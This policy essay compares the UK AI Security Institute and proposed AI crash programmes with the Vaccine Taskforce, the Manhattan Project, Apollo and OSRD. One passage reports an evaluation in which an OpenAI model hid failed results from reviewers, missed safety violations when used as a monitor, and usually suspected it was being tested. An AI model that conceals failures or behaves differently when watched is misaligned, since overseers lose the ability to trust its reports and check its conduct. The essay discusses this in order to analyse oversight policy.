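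Bingham left at the end of 2020, when the first vaccines were already in use. Critics had objected that Johnson appointed her without an open competition and that her husband was a Treasury minister. The taskforce's results largely ended these objections, but a body that quickly recruits its leaders from the industry it deals with will always face similar ones.

### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which it said was modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce. A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI system that developers can build other products on. The initial plan was partly industrial, since ministers also wanted British capability in these systems and wider use of them in public services.

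Safety became the main purpose after June, when Sunak appointed Ian Hogarth as chair. Hogarth, a technology investor, had recently written a Financial Times essay urging companies to slow the race to "God-like AI". Like Bingham, he came from outside government and had direct access to the prime minister. He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models.

Hogarth described the Taskforce as a start-up inside government and reported its progress as a start-up might. In his first report, in September 2023, he wrote that the government had employed only one researcher in frontier AI when he arrived. He renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce and announced an advisory board that included the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio. He had also recruited Yarin Gal from Oxford and David Krueger from Cambridge. The second report, at the end of October, added Jade Leung from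 OpenAI and put the research team's combined experience at 150 years, three times the earlier figure. These were impressive hires for a few months' work, but they were inputs, and Hogarth had no measure of output comparable to Bingham's count of doses under contract.

Within days Sunak turned the Taskforce into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute, with Hogarth still its chair. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). The new name emphasized crime and national security, and some observers feared that AISI would stop studying whether AI systems might escape human control. Kyle wrote to Parliament that this research would continue, warning that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misused them. AISI has kept working on alignment.

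### What AISI does, and with what

Much of AISI's work starts when a company gives it a model before release. Its staff measure what the model can do in dangerous fields such as hacking, try to get round its safeguards against misuse, and tell the company what they found. The company decides what to fix and when to release the model. AISI had tested over 30 models by April 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament by the minister Kanishka Narayan (2026).

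The AI Security Institute lists over 100 technical staff on its website, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and advertises "priority access to top models". It also does its own research. In one comparison of hacking ability, it found that two leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Measuring this gap helps the government estimate how long the country has to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes freely available.

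*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls AISI highly effective. It credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, attracting good people on lower salaries than companies pay, and building Inspect, a free testing tool that several other national institutes use. Ministers also rely on AISI. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, cited AISI's testing of the model in his *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026) to warn companies about a new kind of cyber attack.

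Funding has grown, although AISI's share is hard to separate out. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reports £500 million in the latest Budget for testing frontier AI, defending against cyber attacks with AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. Even if all of this money went to AISI, it would be a small fraction of what the government set aside for vaccines.

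Access to models has been less dependable than the website suggests. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that a committee of MPs found in 2024 that AISI had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release. Access had improved by June 2026, when a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was among a handful of organisations to have had both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

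Three months later the White House asked AI companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI got its access back after 17 days. The Financial Times also reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the Liberal Democrat leader raised this report with the prime minister in the Commons.

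### The letter of 29 November 2026

At the end of November 2026, Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, received a four-page letter from AISI, signed by its director, Henry de Zoete, and its director of research, Nate Burnikell. Burnham asked the institute to publish it. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) argued that AI companies were handing more and more of their research to AI systems, and that methods for supervising those systems were not keeping up.

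Part of the evidence was AISI's measurements of AI's hacking ability. Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete on its own had been doubling every eight months, which is almost threefold growth in a year. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, which is more than fivefold growth in a year, and the strongest models since then were improving faster still.

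The other part concerned the companies' own laboratories. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives two figures from the letter. Anthropic said AI was leading 26 percent of its research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. OpenAI estimated that its research agents' work in September was worth about twice what it paid its human researchers, excluding pay in shares. If this continues, AI systems may design their successors with little human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", as quoted in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

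They were more pessimistic about safety methods, writing that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend, and that there is no reliable evidence that present techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. Their main conclusion, quoted by Self (2026) in *Burnham*, was that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they said they "remain highly uncertain". They also warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might arrive only once it had begun.

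AISI's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra makes the worry more concrete. Faisal reports that the model hid failed results from reviewers. When AISI used it to review transcripts, it missed known safety violations in 19 percent of them, and in 51 percent when it could also see a written chain of thought. In 85 percent of runs it suspected that someone was examining it, which is awkward for an institute whose main work is testing.

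The letter was dated 29 November. The next day, Burnham raised its warning with a committee of senior MPs. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also called for international agreement on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and the prevention of misuse, which Britain would pursue through its G20 presidency. He had already questioned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Prime Minister's Office also announced a review of cyber defences across government, prompted by a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that appeared to have used AI.

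The response was quick, but none of these measures gave AISI new powers over companies. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with testing. He could not get a missing safety technique by ordering it, as Churchill had got typists in 1941.

### How much of the vaccine model carried over

The Vaccine Taskforce's direct access to the prime minister carried over to the AI institute and has lasted through two changes of prime minister. Fast hiring from outside government also carried over. This was probably the most valuable thing to copy in 2023, because a government with one frontier AI researcher could not have judged what the companies were telling it.

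The Taskforce model also brought a risk of conflicts of interest. In September 2026 the chair of the House of Commons science committee wrote to the government with concerns about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, who had accepted a global lobbying role. A body with access to the top of government can also be weakly accountable elsewhere. Liam Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete that MPs had asked for a meeting in July and that AISI had not confirmed the request for almost two months.

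The Treasury committed money to both the Vaccine Taskforce and AISI before there were results, but Bingham's money bought influence over the companies. Manufacturers that dealt with her got large orders and help with their trials, and they would have lost both if they had withdrawn. AISI doesn't buy the models it tests. It can offer companies free, skilled testing, some reassurance for the public and good relations with the British government, but a company can do without these when it is in a hurry or when the US government objects.

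The Taskforce's portfolio approach is hard to transfer to AI alignment, even though AISI funds several lines of alignment research at once. Backing seven vaccine candidates was useful because large clinical trials then showed which ones prevented illness. Alignment has no trial of that kind, so a funder could back seven methods and still not know which of them, if any, to rely on.

When ministers copied the Vaccine Taskforce for AI, the most important thing missing was a counterpart to the MHRA. The Taskforce had every reason to want its vaccines approved, but its speed was acceptable because the MHRA, a separate regulator, judged their safety and could refuse approval. AISI's daily work resembles the scientific side of the MHRA much more than it resembles Bingham's purchasing team, because AISI examines models that others have made and want to sell. Yet when its scientists find a serious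 fault, no British authority has a general power to keep the model off the market.

AISI also has no finish date, whereas Bingham could leave once people were receiving vaccines that worked. Each AISI test covers only the version of the AI model it received, and the next model may arrive within months. The founders seem to have recognised this early, since Hogarth's Taskforce became a permanent institute less than five months after his appointment. But people will accept low pay and long hours for six months in an emergency, and it is much harder to run an organisation that way for years while companies bid for the same staff.

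### The argument over legal powers

Governments have changed their minds about whether AISI should have a statutory footing. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, an earlier response to MPs promised to give the institute one and to set binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. Even then, the stated aim for AISI was to strengthen its voluntary work with developers.

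In March 2025 the minister Feryal Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, still spoke of a clear ambition to legislate. By July, when an MP asked whether AISI would get statutory powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI at the point of use. That approach suits a medical device or a lending system that contains AI, but it does much less to address a dangerous ability in a general-purpose model, which may matter before anyone puts the model to a particular use.

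*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, makes the fullest case for powers. Published eleven days before AISI's letter, it calls the institute's work invaluable but points out that AISI is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or hear about an incident, and it does not settle what happens when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee's list of ten gaps includes the lack of powers to obtain models, require incident reports and restrict or halt a release. The committee also wants controls on how companies use models internally before release, the stage at which the automated research described in AISI's letter takes place.

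An exchange in the following weeks supported the committee's point. METR, an independent evaluator, had studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and had published a redacted report. The committee asked for more. On 4 December, in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Pip White (2026) refused to supply the full version because it contained commercially sensitive information that could help other developers move faster. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify. The reason is serious, but the company alone currently decides how much weight to give it.

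The case for leaving AISI as it is rests on trust. Companies give it unreleased models and discuss weaknesses that would embarrass them or help an attacker. They may do this partly because its staff are scientists who cannot fine them or block a launch. Companies would probably talk to a regulator through lawyers, and might supply only what the law required. Enforcement would also take up the time of AISI's technical staff, who number little more than a hundred. Most leading developers are in the United States and China, and British law reaches them only when they do business in Britain. A company that found the rules too burdensome could release its models late in Britain, or not at all.

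This argument was stronger before September 2026, when the White House intervened and AISI's lack of regulatory power did not protect its access. A British statute probably would not have protected it either, since an American company facing contradictory demands from the two governments would have strong reasons to obey its own. A statute could, however, make testing a condition of release in Britain. British users would then have to wait for a model to be tested, and the requirement would not cover models that a company used only inside its American laboratories.

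The vaccine precedent suggests a way to keep some of the companies' trust. In 2020 the Vaccine Taskforce worked closely with the companies, while a separate regulator could refuse to approve their vaccines. Parliament could likewise give a regulator the power to demand tests of AI models and stop a release, while AISI carries out the tests. Companies would still know a bad result might reach the regulator, so they would be less frank with AISI than they are now. That seems worth accepting for the most dangerous models, provided the law also protects confidential material and the regulator can understand what AISI sends it.

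In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech he gave as AI minister in October, Narayan (2026) compared AISI's scientists to the Bletchley codebreakers and promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He opened with a different precedent, the factory inspectorate of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, he said, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them, so it appointed four inspectors. Those inspectors could enter a mill without the owner's consent, whereas AISI still needs an invitation, although it has far more experts than the inspectorate had at the start.

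## The Manhattan Project and Apollo: crash programmes

The Vaccine Taskforce paid companies to develop and make a product the government wanted. People who want governments to take charge of AI work more directly usually cite the Manhattan Project, or else Apollo, which landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969. Both were crash programmes, meaning centrally directed, heavily funded efforts to reach a technical goal as fast as possible.

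"A Manhattan Project for AI" can mean either a state programme to find out how advanced AI systems fail and how to control them, or a state-backed race to build those systems before China does.

### How the bomb project worked

President Roosevelt set up a small Uranium Committee in October 1939, but for three years it achieved little. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) describes it as badly run and short of resources. Its chairman filed away a British report on how to make a bomb and didn't show it to his scientists, and a physicist had to fly over from Britain to find out why nobody had replied. In September 1942 the Army put General Leslie Groves in charge of the bomb project, and the government gave it a high priority rating for scarce supplies. The project spent more than a hundred times as much in the next three years as in the previous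 three.

The Army built and guarded secret towns for the Manhattan Project, and CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* proposes that it play a similar role again. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which separated uranium, took 60 percent of the project's money. Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium, took 20 percent, and Los Alamos in New Mexico, where scientists designed the bombs, took 4 percent.

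Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that the simpler kind of bomb needs, and chemistry cannot separate it from the rest. Engineers had several ideas for separating it physically but could not know which would work on an industrial scale, so Groves paid for more than one at once. An electromagnetic plant and a gaseous diffusion plant each took about a quarter of the whole budget. Late in the war the managers realised that each method was most efficient at a different stage, and ran them in series.

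The second kind of bomb used plutonium, which Hanford's reactors were to make from uranium. Before those reactors started up, scientists discovered that reactor-made plutonium would fizzle in the simple design, which fired one piece of metal into another. Los Alamos had to develop implosion, in which precisely shaped explosives crush a ball of plutonium from every side. Both kinds of bomb were ready at almost the same time, and the United States dropped one of each on Japan, three days apart, in August 1945.

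The Manhattan Project cost $1.83 billion, about as much as the United States spent on the war every nine days. In June 1944 it employed just over 125,000 people, nearly one in every thousand Americans. Working conditions were bad and turnover was high, so about half a million people worked on it at some point. Roughly two thirds of both the money and the labour went into construction.

Most of these workers did not know what they were making, because Groves had each person told only what the job required. The secrecy extended to Congress. *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein for the Federation of American Scientists, quotes Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, warning Roosevelt that defending the budget before a committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". The early money therefore came from funds the president could spend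 at his own discretion. Bush had guessed that the bomb would cost $400 million. It ended up costing about five times that, and hardly anyone outside the project was in a position to object.

Los Alamos was a partial exception. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, persuaded Groves to let the scientists there discuss the whole problem with one another, and held a weekly colloquium for them.

### Apollo in public

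President Kennedy announced Apollo's goal to Congress in May 1961 and set the end of the decade as the deadline. Congress voted on the programme's funding every year. NASA, the civilian space agency, managed the programme, while private contractors built most of the hardware. Boeing, North American Aviation and Douglas each made one stage of the Saturn V rocket, and Grumman made the lunar lander. When a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test in 1967, NASA had to answer for it in congressional hearings.

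Wellerstein notes that many Americans saw Apollo, despite its openness, as extravagant Cold War propaganda at a time of unrest at home. Apollo differed from the Manhattan Project in style, but the chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar argues in Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project* that both were mainly feats of engineering, carried out after others had settled the basic science.

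### Hammond's programme for safety

In May 2023 Samuel Hammond proposed a crash programme for safety, first in Politico and then in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). The US government would compel the leading AI companies to disclose their plans in confidence and work together on alignment. It would also build its own air-gapped data centres, with no connection to outside networks, so that a dangerous system could not escape onto the internet. Researchers would study failures there, and would sometimes deliberately train a model to behave badly.

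Hammond sorts AI research into three tiers, like the safety levels of biological laboratories:

- **Green** covers work that uses or extends existing models. Companies would carry on as before.
- **Orange** covers models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Companies would disclose their plans, accept tests and audits, and keep the weights to themselves.
- **Red** covers the largest and riskiest training runs. Companies could carry these out only in the government's secured data centres.

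Other government data centres would let outside scientists do interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model. Hammond cites an OpenAI study to show how much of this work remained. The study used GPT-4 to explain the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller model, but only about 1,000 of the explanations accounted for most of what a neuron did.

Hammond admits that "a Manhattan Project for X" is a cliché that seldom deserves the hype. He thinks AI is the rare exception, because it may be more dangerous than nuclear weapons and because time is short. He also chose the comparison to set himself apart from people who want to pause research. The Manhattan Project tried to master a dangerous technology, and he wants the government to do the same by training models far more powerful than companies would find worth paying for. The government would then learn what such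 models can do years before they reach the market.

This makes his proposal closer to a race than its title suggests. He concedes that the programme might go straight to a superintelligence, and says he would rather test that possibility under controlled conditions. But nobody yet knows whether the controls would work on such a system, and the programme is partly meant to find out.

### The race to build it

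The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the report defines as AI at least as good as people at every kind of thinking. It proposes that Congress allow multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and that the secretary of defense give their supplies a "DX" rating, which moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue much as Groves's priority rating did. Neither measure would make AGI safer. All twelve commissioners voted for the report.

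Chris Wright, the energy secretary, adopted the comparison in February 2025 while visiting Oak Ridge, now a national laboratory. The laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit* reports his call for a "Manhattan Project 2". *We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2*, from the Nashville public radio station WPLN, reports that he also called it critical for the United States to win "this race".

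That November President Trump signed an order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calling for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Energy Department leads the mission, which applies AI to scientific problems in fields such as fusion energy, biotechnology and critical materials. The department must connect its supercomputers, datasets and automated laboratories in a single platform for training scientific models and using AI agents to test hypotheses. The order refers to a race for dominance in AI, but it creates no central project to build AGI. It includes rules on cybersecurity and vetting users but does not address alignment.

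A year later Genesis looks like a large research-funding programme with many goals. The Department of Energy counted 297 projects in the first year in *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). In July, Washenko (2026) reported in *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* that several federal agencies were contributing. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* that companies including Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits by October. The platform was unfinished in September 2026, when the Department of Energy's web page for the programme, *The Genesis Mission* (2025), still said the mission "is building" it.

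Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, wants to double the productivity of science within a decade. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Gil disputes claims that his office is diverting research funds to the mission. In Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), he says the mission will last only if Congress increases research funding and passes a law to establish it. Groves could avoid such public arguments because he worked in secret during a war.

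### The case for Apollo instead

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen and Craig Martell want the United States to lead in AGI but think the Commission chose the wrong model. The Manhattan Project built one weapon for one use, whereas AGI would be useful almost everywhere. They therefore expect the country that applies AGI most widely to gain the most, and wide use requires public trust. Nuclear power has, by their count, caused 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, yet it lost public trust because people associated it with bombs and feared radiation. They think that secret, military work on AGI would invite the same suspicion.

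The proposed Apollo-style programme would be open and civilian. It would fund education, uses of AI in health care and government, and technical approaches that companies neglect. It would also expand the supply of data and electricity. Safety and security research is one of its seven aims, partly on the grounds that serious accidents would make people slower to adopt AI.

Chessen and Martell also fear that a second Manhattan Project would provoke a militarised race with China, which might win because it is so good at building power stations and data centres. They think that presenting AGI as a peaceful scientific endeavour would reduce the risk. Apollo is an odd precedent for this because it was a race against the Soviet Union, though it does show that rivals can compete over something other than weapons. Reaching the Moon first brought mainly prestige, but AGI would also bring military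 power, so a civilian American programme would give the Chinese government little reassurance.

An AI programme modelled on Apollo would be easier for Congress and the public to scrutinise than one modelled on the Manhattan Project. The technical problem would still be unlike building a rocket, since Apollo's engineers knew what they had to build almost as clearly as Groves's did.

### What the same share of output buys today

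In 1944, its most expensive year, the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4 percent of US output. The same share of today's output, which is more than $30 trillion a year, would be about $120 billion. Chessen and Martell, who say Apollo took a similar share, give a rounder figure of $100 billion.

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. That is about six times the Manhattan Project's peak rate. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone, and Amazon plans to spend $220 billion for the year. The total is nearly three times what it was two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a figure of up to $828 billion for five technology companies.

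The comparison is rough because capital spending includes warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, some of it goes abroad, and it leaves out researchers' pay. But these errors would have to be enormous to bring the companies' spending below Groves's. In 2019, Martin and Halina wrote in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that no AI project came near such sums and that only a wealthy state, probably at war, could provide them, but private companies have since done so in peacetime.

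Money is not the scarce input for building advanced AI, since a government that spent $120 billion a year on the Commission's race would add about a sixth to what four companies already spend. Genesis, at $5 billion, is about 4 percent of one peak Manhattan Project year, so the executive order's comparison is hard to take literally.

The same figures weaken one of Hammond's main arguments. In 2023 he put the cost of training GPT-4 at no more than $200 million, so a government with several billion dollars could have trained models well beyond anything the companies had. The government would now need to spend on the companies' scale to get ahead of them, or gain access to their unreleased models, which is roughly what AISI tries to do in Britain. His secured data centres could still be valuable for studying dangerous behaviour, since many such experiments do not need the largest model.

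Safety research could still be short of money even though AI as a whole is not. Scientific work accounted for about 8 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost, and 8 percent of $120 billion is nearly $10 billion. AISI's alignment fund, by comparison, is £15 million. The United States could easily afford $10 billion a year, but it is much less clear who would do the research and what they would work on.

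Ord separates the Manhattan Project's tasks into "grind", which progresses steadily with money and labour, and "insight", which depends on a few very able people. The United States could hire tens of thousands of builders, but it could not produce many more elite physicists before the war ended. It had so many partly because Hitler had driven Jewish scientists out of Europe. The wartime teams lacked the insight needed to separate uranium with centrifuges, and gave up on the method after settling too early on a poor design. After the war, small groups solved the problem with fairly minor changes, and centrifuges became about 50 times more efficient than the other methods.

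AI may change this division, because AI companies already use AI systems for a growing share of their research. Spending on compute might therefore produce some of the insight that Groves could not buy. People would still have to judge whether alignment results were right, and their capacity to do so could become the new limit.

### A device and a research problem

Martin and Halina also argue that crash funding suited the bomb because physicists had already found the principles behind it. By 1942 the project could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics. Its goal was clear, and after the Trinity test of July 1945 everyone involved knew they had succeeded. AI researchers, by contrast, had no theory of intelligence and no agreed way to recognise AGI, so Martin and Halina thought a crash programme would be a much riskier investment.

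This argument now looks weak when applied to building AI. Companies put huge sums into larger models without first discovering the principles of intelligence, and the models became far more capable. The argument still holds for alignment because researchers have neither a reliable method nor a decisive test.

*Manhattan project for aligned AI*, a forum post, describes a hypothetical late emergency programme with dozens of the best AI scientists and a budget of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. According to the post, even this would be unlikely to succeed in a few years without a roadmap. One reader replied that once physicists knew how much uranium-235 a bomb required and how fast a plant could separate it, they could work out how long the job would take with little more than simple division.

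Ord reports that in 1941 the British thought a bomb needed 10 kilograms of uranium-235, but the one dropped on Hiroshima contained five or six times as much. The American separation plants cost over forty times the British estimate. Despite these poor estimates, managers could measure their progress in kilograms, and if either the uranium or the plutonium bomb fell behind schedule, they could put more money into it. The manager of an alignment programme would have no comparable measure of progress.

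The bomb project met some serious scientific surprises. Implosion was exceptionally difficult, and Ord doubts that Los Alamos could have finished it in time without three particular experts. A crash programme can evidently survive such surprises when its goal stays fixed and it has other routes to that goal.

The forum post recommends preparing for an emergency programme before anyone needs it. Some researchers would make the danger clearer, so that leading scientists agree on what the problem is. Others would narrow down the possible approaches until a large team could develop one quickly. Hammond's programme would fit into this preparatory stage, since it could produce useful results without producing an aligned AGI. If its researchers found and understood a dangerous failure, they would have better evidence for deciding whether to continue, and Hammond says such evidence might justify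 shutting everything down.

### One owner or several companies

Private firms did much of the Manhattan Project's work. DuPont, for example, built the plutonium reactors at Hanford. But the government owned the result, and no company had its own bomb business to protect. CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI* contrasts this with Genesis, whose private partners were to build the platform on commercial terms that the government had yet to settle.

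A state monopoly on AGI would require today's companies to hand over their main business. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, examines how the United States might bring this about. The Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept defence contracts and direct the supply of essential materials and facilities. On a literal reading, the government could use it to monopolise the necessary compute, effectively banning frontier training anywhere else. Experts dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without support from Congress or the courts.

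The researchers would be at least as hard to gather as the machines. In 1942 the war had put most of the relevant American physicists at the government's disposal, and they accepted isolation and strict secrecy because they feared a Nazi bomb. Martin and Halina doubt that a modern state has the authority to command AI researchers in this way. But a state could offer AI companies protection in exchange for access, which seems more realistic than nationalisation. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that developers may be unable to protect model weights from a determined foreign state without government help.

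Leaving the companies in charge has dangers too. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are distorting AI policy, but she finds one useful. The US president alone can decide to launch nuclear weapons. The heads of frontier AI companies also make decisions that could harm millions of people, although the harm would come later, when others misused the models. Many Americans are uneasy about the president's sole authority, and she sees a similar concern about the companies. A central AGI project would still concentrate this power, but in the hands of whoever ran the project.

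Gibbons wants the government to have "space and time" to deal with the threats from advanced AI. The Commission's race would give the government less of both. A safety programme like Hammond's might give it more time, provided the programme did not speed up the development of the systems it was studying.

### Spies at Los Alamos

Groves's secrecy failed against the Soviet Union, the country that mattered most after the war. According to Ord, the head of the Soviet bomb programme noted in 1944 that his latest batch of stolen material ran to about 3,000 pages, and another Soviet source put the total after the war at about 10,000.

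The Soviet spy John Cairncross sent Moscow a summary of the British bomb research in September 1941, at about the time American scientists saw it. In 1943 Soviet physicists learned from espionage that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would make plutonium for a bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, later supplied a detailed account of the implosion design. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet bomb programme one to two years.

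Sometimes secrecy gave information away. As early as 1940 Soviet scientists inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb, because the names of prominent physicists had disappeared from the journals. In 1945 the US government published an official account of the project, then removed one sentence about a reactor problem from the next edition. Soviet readers found the omission by comparing the two versions line by line.

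Ord draws on the Manhattan Project to argue against developing powerful AI first and leaving safety work until just before it reaches general intelligence. Even a developer with security as tight as Los Alamos's should expect its key ideas to leak between two months and two years after a breakthrough. Its rivals would then be close behind, leaving it almost no lead to use for safety work. Ord concludes that safety and control research has to proceed alongside capabilities research.

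He admits that only the Soviet Union spied this successfully, and that it had unusual help from people who believed in communism. The Soviet Union was also an American ally at the time, which made the spies' choice easier. He calls his forecast that spying will remain effective a guess, but model weights are a further reason to accept it. Fuchs could pass on a design, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and factories, and it did not have a bomb until 1949. Someone who steals the weights of an AI system has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it.

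Wellerstein observes that the Manhattan Project's secrecy kept Congress and the public out of the discussion but did not keep information from Stalin. A safety programme needs to spread its findings, and Hammond's plan partly allows for this by confining the most dangerous models to top-secret sites and opening others to outside researchers. He would still have to decide who could publish a method discovered at a secret site, and how soon.

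### Who could have stopped it

The Manhattan Project began as insurance against a German bomb. Germany never ran a full production programme. As the American work advanced, people in the project came to assume that the United States would use the bomb whether or not its enemy had one, and the target shifted from Germany to Japan. Wellerstein calls this mission creep and says secrecy hid it, since fewer than a dozen people had any say in wartime policy on the bomb.

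Scientists who raised objections did not change policy. Bush had told them not to discuss it. In July 1945 Leo Szilard, who had pressed other physicists to keep their results secret, sent President Truman a petition signed by himself and 69 others. It asked Truman not to use the bomb before giving Japan full information and a chance to surrender. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, opposed the petition, and it never reached Truman. By Szilard's account, Byrnes had also said that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. Ord writes that after the petition failed, Groves fired many of the signatories.

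Martin and Halina find only one real similarity between the Manhattan Project and AI, which is that the specialists who build a powerful technology often have little influence over how others use it. The project's leaders also gave little thought to what would follow. The United States ended the war without a coherent policy on atomic energy and presented the Baruch Plan for international control only in 1946.

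Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development, but sets out what such a project would need to reduce its risks. Technical staff as well as leaders could call an emergency halt. Before each new stage, the project would have to make a positive case that continuing was safe, and a board of technical experts would have legal power to block the training of a new model. The project would report dangerous abilities through an emergency channel like the one American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, that channel cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

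These measures would work only if the government were willing to accept delays. A safety programme could treat a refusal from the board as a useful finding. In the Commission's race, every refusal would look like a concession to China, and the president and Congress would face pressure to overrule the board or never create it.

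## What other goal-directed research programmes show

Mission-driven research organises scientists around a stated practical goal instead of their own questions. Governments have started many programmes of this kind, and plenty fell short of their goals or drifted from them. People want to copy the Manhattan Project and Apollo because both succeeded, but for that reason the two may be a poor guide to what such programmes usually achieve.

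### Why failures seldom become models

Alex Wellerstein, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, used Google's alert service and found somebody calling for a "new Manhattan Project" almost every week, for causes ranging from cancer to nutritional supplements. The phrase was rare in American books during the Cold War and became common only after the Soviet Union fell. In *Technology policy and global warming*, Mowery, Nelson and Martin (2010) responded to writers who thought climate change was urgent enough to need a Manhattan Project or an Apollo program.

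Foray, Mowery and Nelson (2012), in *Public R&D and social challenges*, complain that specialists debating research policy also know little about past mission-driven programmes other than those two, although rich countries have run large ones in defence, health, farming and energy for decades.

This is selection bias, and it can make a common feature look like the cause of success. Suppose governments launch 50 programmes and put a single powerful director in charge of 40 of them. Ten programmes succeed, and eight of the ten have such a director. Someone who studies only the successes will conclude that a powerful director explains them. But 32 of the 40 failures also had one, the same 80 percent, so the director made no difference.

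The remedy is to study failures as well as successes, preferably among programmes that operated under similar rules. The agency that first ran America's atomic research is a useful case because it also ran dozens of other programmes, some of which failed.

### The Office of Scientific Research and Development

In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, who led a scientific foundation in Washington, persuaded President Roosevelt to create a committee for research on new weapons. A year later it became part of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which also covered medicine and lasted until 1947. OSRD spent $536 million on more than 2,500 contracts, according to *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022). The contracts paid for work on radar, rockets, penicillin, malaria drugs and much else, and together cost less than a third as much as the Manhattan Project.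 OSRD spent about $18 million on nuclear fission before the Army took over that work.

OSRD ran almost no laboratories of its own. For weapons research, a small section of civilian specialists talked to officers who knew the problem in the field, then drafted a proposal that named a likely contractor, a cost and a duration. A committee voted on proposals every week and Bush made the final decision. For medical research, laboratories instead sent in their own proposals and panels of experts graded them, which was new at the time.

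Contractors usually started work on the basis of a letter, weeks or months before anyone signed the contract. Under the contract, they had to investigate a problem and report by a certain date, but they could choose the method. It typically ran for about six months, with the understanding that OSRD would extend it if the work went well.

Bush also had to make the work attractive to companies. Several refused to sign contracts that let the government decide who would own their inventions. OSRD then let most firms keep their patents in exchange for a free licence for military use, and it paid overheads as well as direct costs.

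The number of contractors depended on the problem. Radar was a complex system whose parts had to fit together, so OSRD concentrated the work in one laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which employed over 4,000 people at its peak. Research teams could search for a malaria drug independently of each other, so OSRD spread that work among many contractors.

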